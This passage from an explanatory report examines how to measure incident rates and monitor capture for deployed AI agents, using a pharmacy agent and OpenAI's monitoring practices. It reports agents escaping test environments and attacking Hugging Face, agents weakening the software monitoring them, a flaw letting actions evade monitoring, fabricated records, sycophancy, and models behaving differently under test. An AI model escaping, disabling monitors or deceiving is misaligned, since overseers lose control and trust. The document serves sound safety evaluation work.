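Staff can test the monitor with invented incidents. They copy real sessions, change the drug or the dose, and add the copies to the monitor's queue without telling the pharmacists who check its flags. If 45 of 50 planted incidents reach the confirmed list, the capture probability for incidents of these kinds is about 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. This estimate is far more precise than the audit's and takes a tiny fraction of the work.

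A 90% detection rate also contradicts the audit. If the 40 confirmed cases were 90% of the total, the monitor would have missed only about four, and the auditors would have had less than a 1% chance of finding one. The most likely explanation is that the planted errors were easier to notice than the real ones, because people plant the errors they can think of.

Suppose 45 of the planted incidents were obvious, such as a tenfold dose, and the monitor caught 44 of them. The other five were subtle, such as a dose based on a child's weight two years earlier, and it caught one. The overall result is 90%, but if nine in ten real incidents are subtle, the capture probability in use is

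0.1 × 44/45 + 0.9 × 1/5 = 28%.

The owner should report the result for each kind of incident separately. Even then, planting incidents can't reveal a kind nobody has thought of.

OpenAI ran a similar test by replaying the behaviour it had recorded during the Hugging Face attack with its current monitors switched on. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. Like Anthropic's tests of its new monitors, the replay provides little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

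Using AI agents to invent the test cases could widen their range. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have provoked models into using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards detect the same behaviour. The results still cover only failures that an auditor agent provoked, and some real failures may arise in other ways.

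### Separate results for riskier uses

An average over all sessions can hide a dangerous use. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million sessions involve high-risk drugs such as blood thinners. A random sample of 20,000 sessions would include only about 400 of these. Even if all 400 had no incidents, the high-risk group could still contain 1,500 missed incidents, or one in 133 sessions.

Auditors can sample such sessions more heavily. In the next table, they check 10,000 sessions from each group, and 400 of the 500 missed incidents involve high-risk drugs.

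| | High-risk drugs | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the year | 200,000 | 9.8 million |
| Missed incidents, unknown to the auditors | 400 | 100 |
| Average number that auditors would find | 20 | 0.1 |
| Estimate if they find 20 and none | 400 (240 to 620) | Up to 2,900 |

For the same effort as before, the auditors find about 20 incidents instead of one, which gives the owner a good estimate for high-risk drugs and many more incidents to examine for causes. The auditors have to weight the results when they combine the groups, because each audited session represents 20 sessions in the first group and 980 in the second.

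However, the audit now shows less about the agent as a whole. The upper limit for the other drugs alone is 2,900, about twice the limit for all sessions after a clean random audit. Targeted sampling is a good way to find incidents, but proving that they are rare still requires a large random sample of the sessions that look safe.

Developers can also misjudge which sessions are risky. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the highest-risk work. The Hugging Face attack began in internal cybersecurity tests, where, according to Diario TI, the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. OpenAI says its LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Such a method helps reviewers find problems quickly, but the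 share of bad conversations among those it selects differs from the share among all conversations.

OpenAI's monitoring now includes a random sample too. The first layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to an AI reviewer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

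This is the closest published match to the audit in the pharmacy example. A 5% sample of 10 million sessions would contain 500,000 sessions. Finding no incidents in the sample would limit the missed incidents to 60 if the reviewer made no mistakes, or to 120 if the reviewer recognised only half of the incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the capture probability without knowing how many incidents were found in the sample and how often the reviewer is wrong.

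### Second detectors and reports from users

A second detector can check the monitor continuously if it works differently. The pharmacy could use a program that compares the barcode on each package with the doctor's electronic prescription. If the program finds 30 incidents that are then confirmed, and the monitor had caught three of them, the monitor's capture probability for errors of this kind is about 10%, close to the audit's estimate. A second AI model that read the same agent explanations as the monitor would be a worse choice, because one convincing explanation could mislead both.

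The agent should also have no access to either detector. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026) describes two cases in October in which OpenAI's agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them.

People can act as the second detector. OpenAI compared an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents with employee reports, and AiNews writes that the monitor identified every incident employees had reported and others they had not. The strength of this result depends on the number of reports. If employees reported ten incidents, the 95% lower limit on the monitor's capture probability is 74%, and if they reported fifty, it is 94%. Both figures apply only to incidents that employees notice.

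Users can find problems that nobody planned to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for a permanent channel for people to report bad experiences with a particular system. Its administrator would combine the reports over time and decide in advance which patterns should lead to action.

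Dai and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. One doctor's complaint might reflect a single mistake. If many complaints concern visits about pregnancy complications, the hospital can restrict the tool's use in maternity care and tell the developer what to fix. They also point out that people on social media share problems likely to attract attention. A formal reporting channel would reduce this bias, but it would still miss harm that users don't notice.

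Reports about the pharmacy agent would therefore contribute little to the estimated rate, but they could improve almost all the other evidence. If several parents reported wrong doses of liquid medicine, staff could plant similar errors, and auditors could treat liquid medicines as a separate high-risk group.

### When a new version makes old evidence invalid

The owner should decide before each release which changes make the old evidence invalid. A new model would require new evidence about everything. A new monitor would not change the agent's true error rate, but it would make the measured capture probability outdated. If the chain started to renew prescriptions for children, the existing results would still apply to adults but not to children.

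Frequent releases increase the number of checks auditors need. If the owner replaces the model every month and auditors spread their 20,000 checks evenly over the year, each version gets about 1,667. If they find no missed incidents in a version's checks, the upper limit on its rate of missed incidents is 1,800 per million, compared with 150 per million for a version that stays in use all year.

Replaying old sessions can reduce the work. The owner could run the new version on a million recorded requests without sending out any drugs. If it chose the same drug and dose as the old version in 990,000 of them, any difference in safety between the versions across the million requests must come from the other 10,000, and pharmacists could check all of those. OpenAI does something similar by having different models continue de-identified conversations from the same point. For agents, it uses another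 language model to simulate tool responses, but warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to a model that its environment is simulated. Recorded requests also can't show how the new version would handle kinds of requests the old one never received.

Existing tests may miss failures that a new model makes possible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and began monitoring whole tasks before restoring limited use.

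Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. These triggers suit a report about what a model can do. An incident rate needs stricter ones, because an update could make the pharmacy agent confuse two similar drug names without changing its capabilities in a way a test would detect.

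### A reviewer who does not answer to the developer

An owner who knows which sessions auditors will check can prepare them, and one who controls publication can leave out a bad result. The outside reviewer should therefore draw the random sample, have access to the original prescriptions, question staff freely and publish even unfavourable findings. Dallas–Fort Worth's "100% compliance" shows that a self-assessment can be unreliable when nobody has these powers.

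AI developers have begun to admit reviewers on narrower terms. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the researchers had access to internal code and documents, and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a summary that OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose what it had removed.

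METR got better terms in one respect earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers still can't see the removed material, but they know whether the reviewers think it matters.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) quotes the company's promise of access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), sets out the terms in more detail:

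- Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
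- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Thezvi welcomes the agreements, but he and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that they fall well short of this. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. An equally important limit for a claim about a deployed system is that the assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so even with complete access they would not show how often an agent harms customers.

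### What counting can't support

Even perfect incident records can't support a strong claim about very rare catastrophes, since a system that averages three per 10 million sessions could still go 10 million sessions without one.

Counts also describe only how the agent behaved in sessions that somebody could check. If it behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, the counts don't show how it behaves in the other sessions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. They separately examined whether the models could tell such tests from real deployment, which affects how far the sabotage results can be trusted, because a model that can tell the difference may behave well only when tested.

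Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, although it had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them, even though its failure rate differed from the rate in real use.

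Developers disagree with some outside researchers about how much such tests prove. Anthropic judged that its Mythos Preview model probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk, and it was "moderately confident" in its assessment. An essay from Redwood Research argues that current assessments are less reliable than developers claim.

### Arguing from design, testing and containment

A safety case can include arguments that don't depend on counting incidents. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three arguments developers could make: the system isn't capable of causing catastrophic harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the system wouldn't use its capabilities to cause it. In its own sketches of safety cases, Anthropic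 hoped that such an argument would put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

The pharmacy's owner could use the first argument by restricting the agent to ordering drugs that a doctor has already prescribed for the patient. The agent then can't order anything else, whatever it concludes. Engineers can test this restriction by sending thousands of forbidden orders themselves instead of waiting for the agent to attempt one.

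The second argument could rest on separate software that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. If that software misses one in 1,000 overdoses and pharmacists miss one in ten, both would miss one in 10,000, unless they share a cause of failure, such as the same out-of-date patient record.

Containment limits the damage when other defences fail, but an argument that relies on it still depends on the measured capture probability. Suppose a new version first handles 1% of sessions, about 274 a day, and the owner withdraws it after the first confirmed incident. If the new version gives every patient the wrong drug, a monitor that captures 7% of incidents will flag about 20 on the first day. If it makes an error in one session in 100, the first flag will take about five days on average, by which time roughly 13 patients will have received a wrong drug. An owner who relied on the planted tests and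 assumed 90% capture would have expected the first flag in less than half a day.

The third argument, that the system will behave well, is the hardest to support, because the evidence comes from tests that the agent might recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Most deployed agents can't be isolated this way. An agent that renews prescriptions, for example, has to reach the pharmacy's systems.

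### What developers have supplied so far

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety practices for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) reports that the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposals, which explicitly exclude deployment, include transcripts that nobody can alter, live monitoring to catch as many misaligned actions as possible, and automatic pauses.

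The next table compares these proposals and the other material from 2025 and 2026 with the evidence that the pharmacy's owner would need.

| Evidence | What developers and institutes supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Version, use and harm | Tests of named models for known kinds of failure | A test score is not a rate of harm in use |
| Log of exposure | OpenAI's proposal for unalterable transcripts | Covers training; some agents have run software unmonitored |
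| Fixed definitions | The OECD's definitions; OpenAI's test criteria | They count different events |
| Measured capture | Replays, auditor agents and a random 5% sample | Outsiders can't check the error rates |
| Results by type of use | Different monitoring for training, internal use and customers | Describes coverage, not incident rates |
| Rules for new versions | Reviews every six months and after certain changes | Small updates can change error rates |
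| Independent reviewer | Pilots by METR, Redwood Research and Apollo, among others | Developers negotiate access and can redact |

OpenAI has the most complete set of published methods here, and its random sample could supply the element that is usually missing. But most of the material concerns training and the company's own use of its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) describes monitoring that covers all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only selected external deployments. A business that buys an agent therefore can't apply the developer's measured incident rate to its own customers. It would have to log its own sessions and pay for its own audit.
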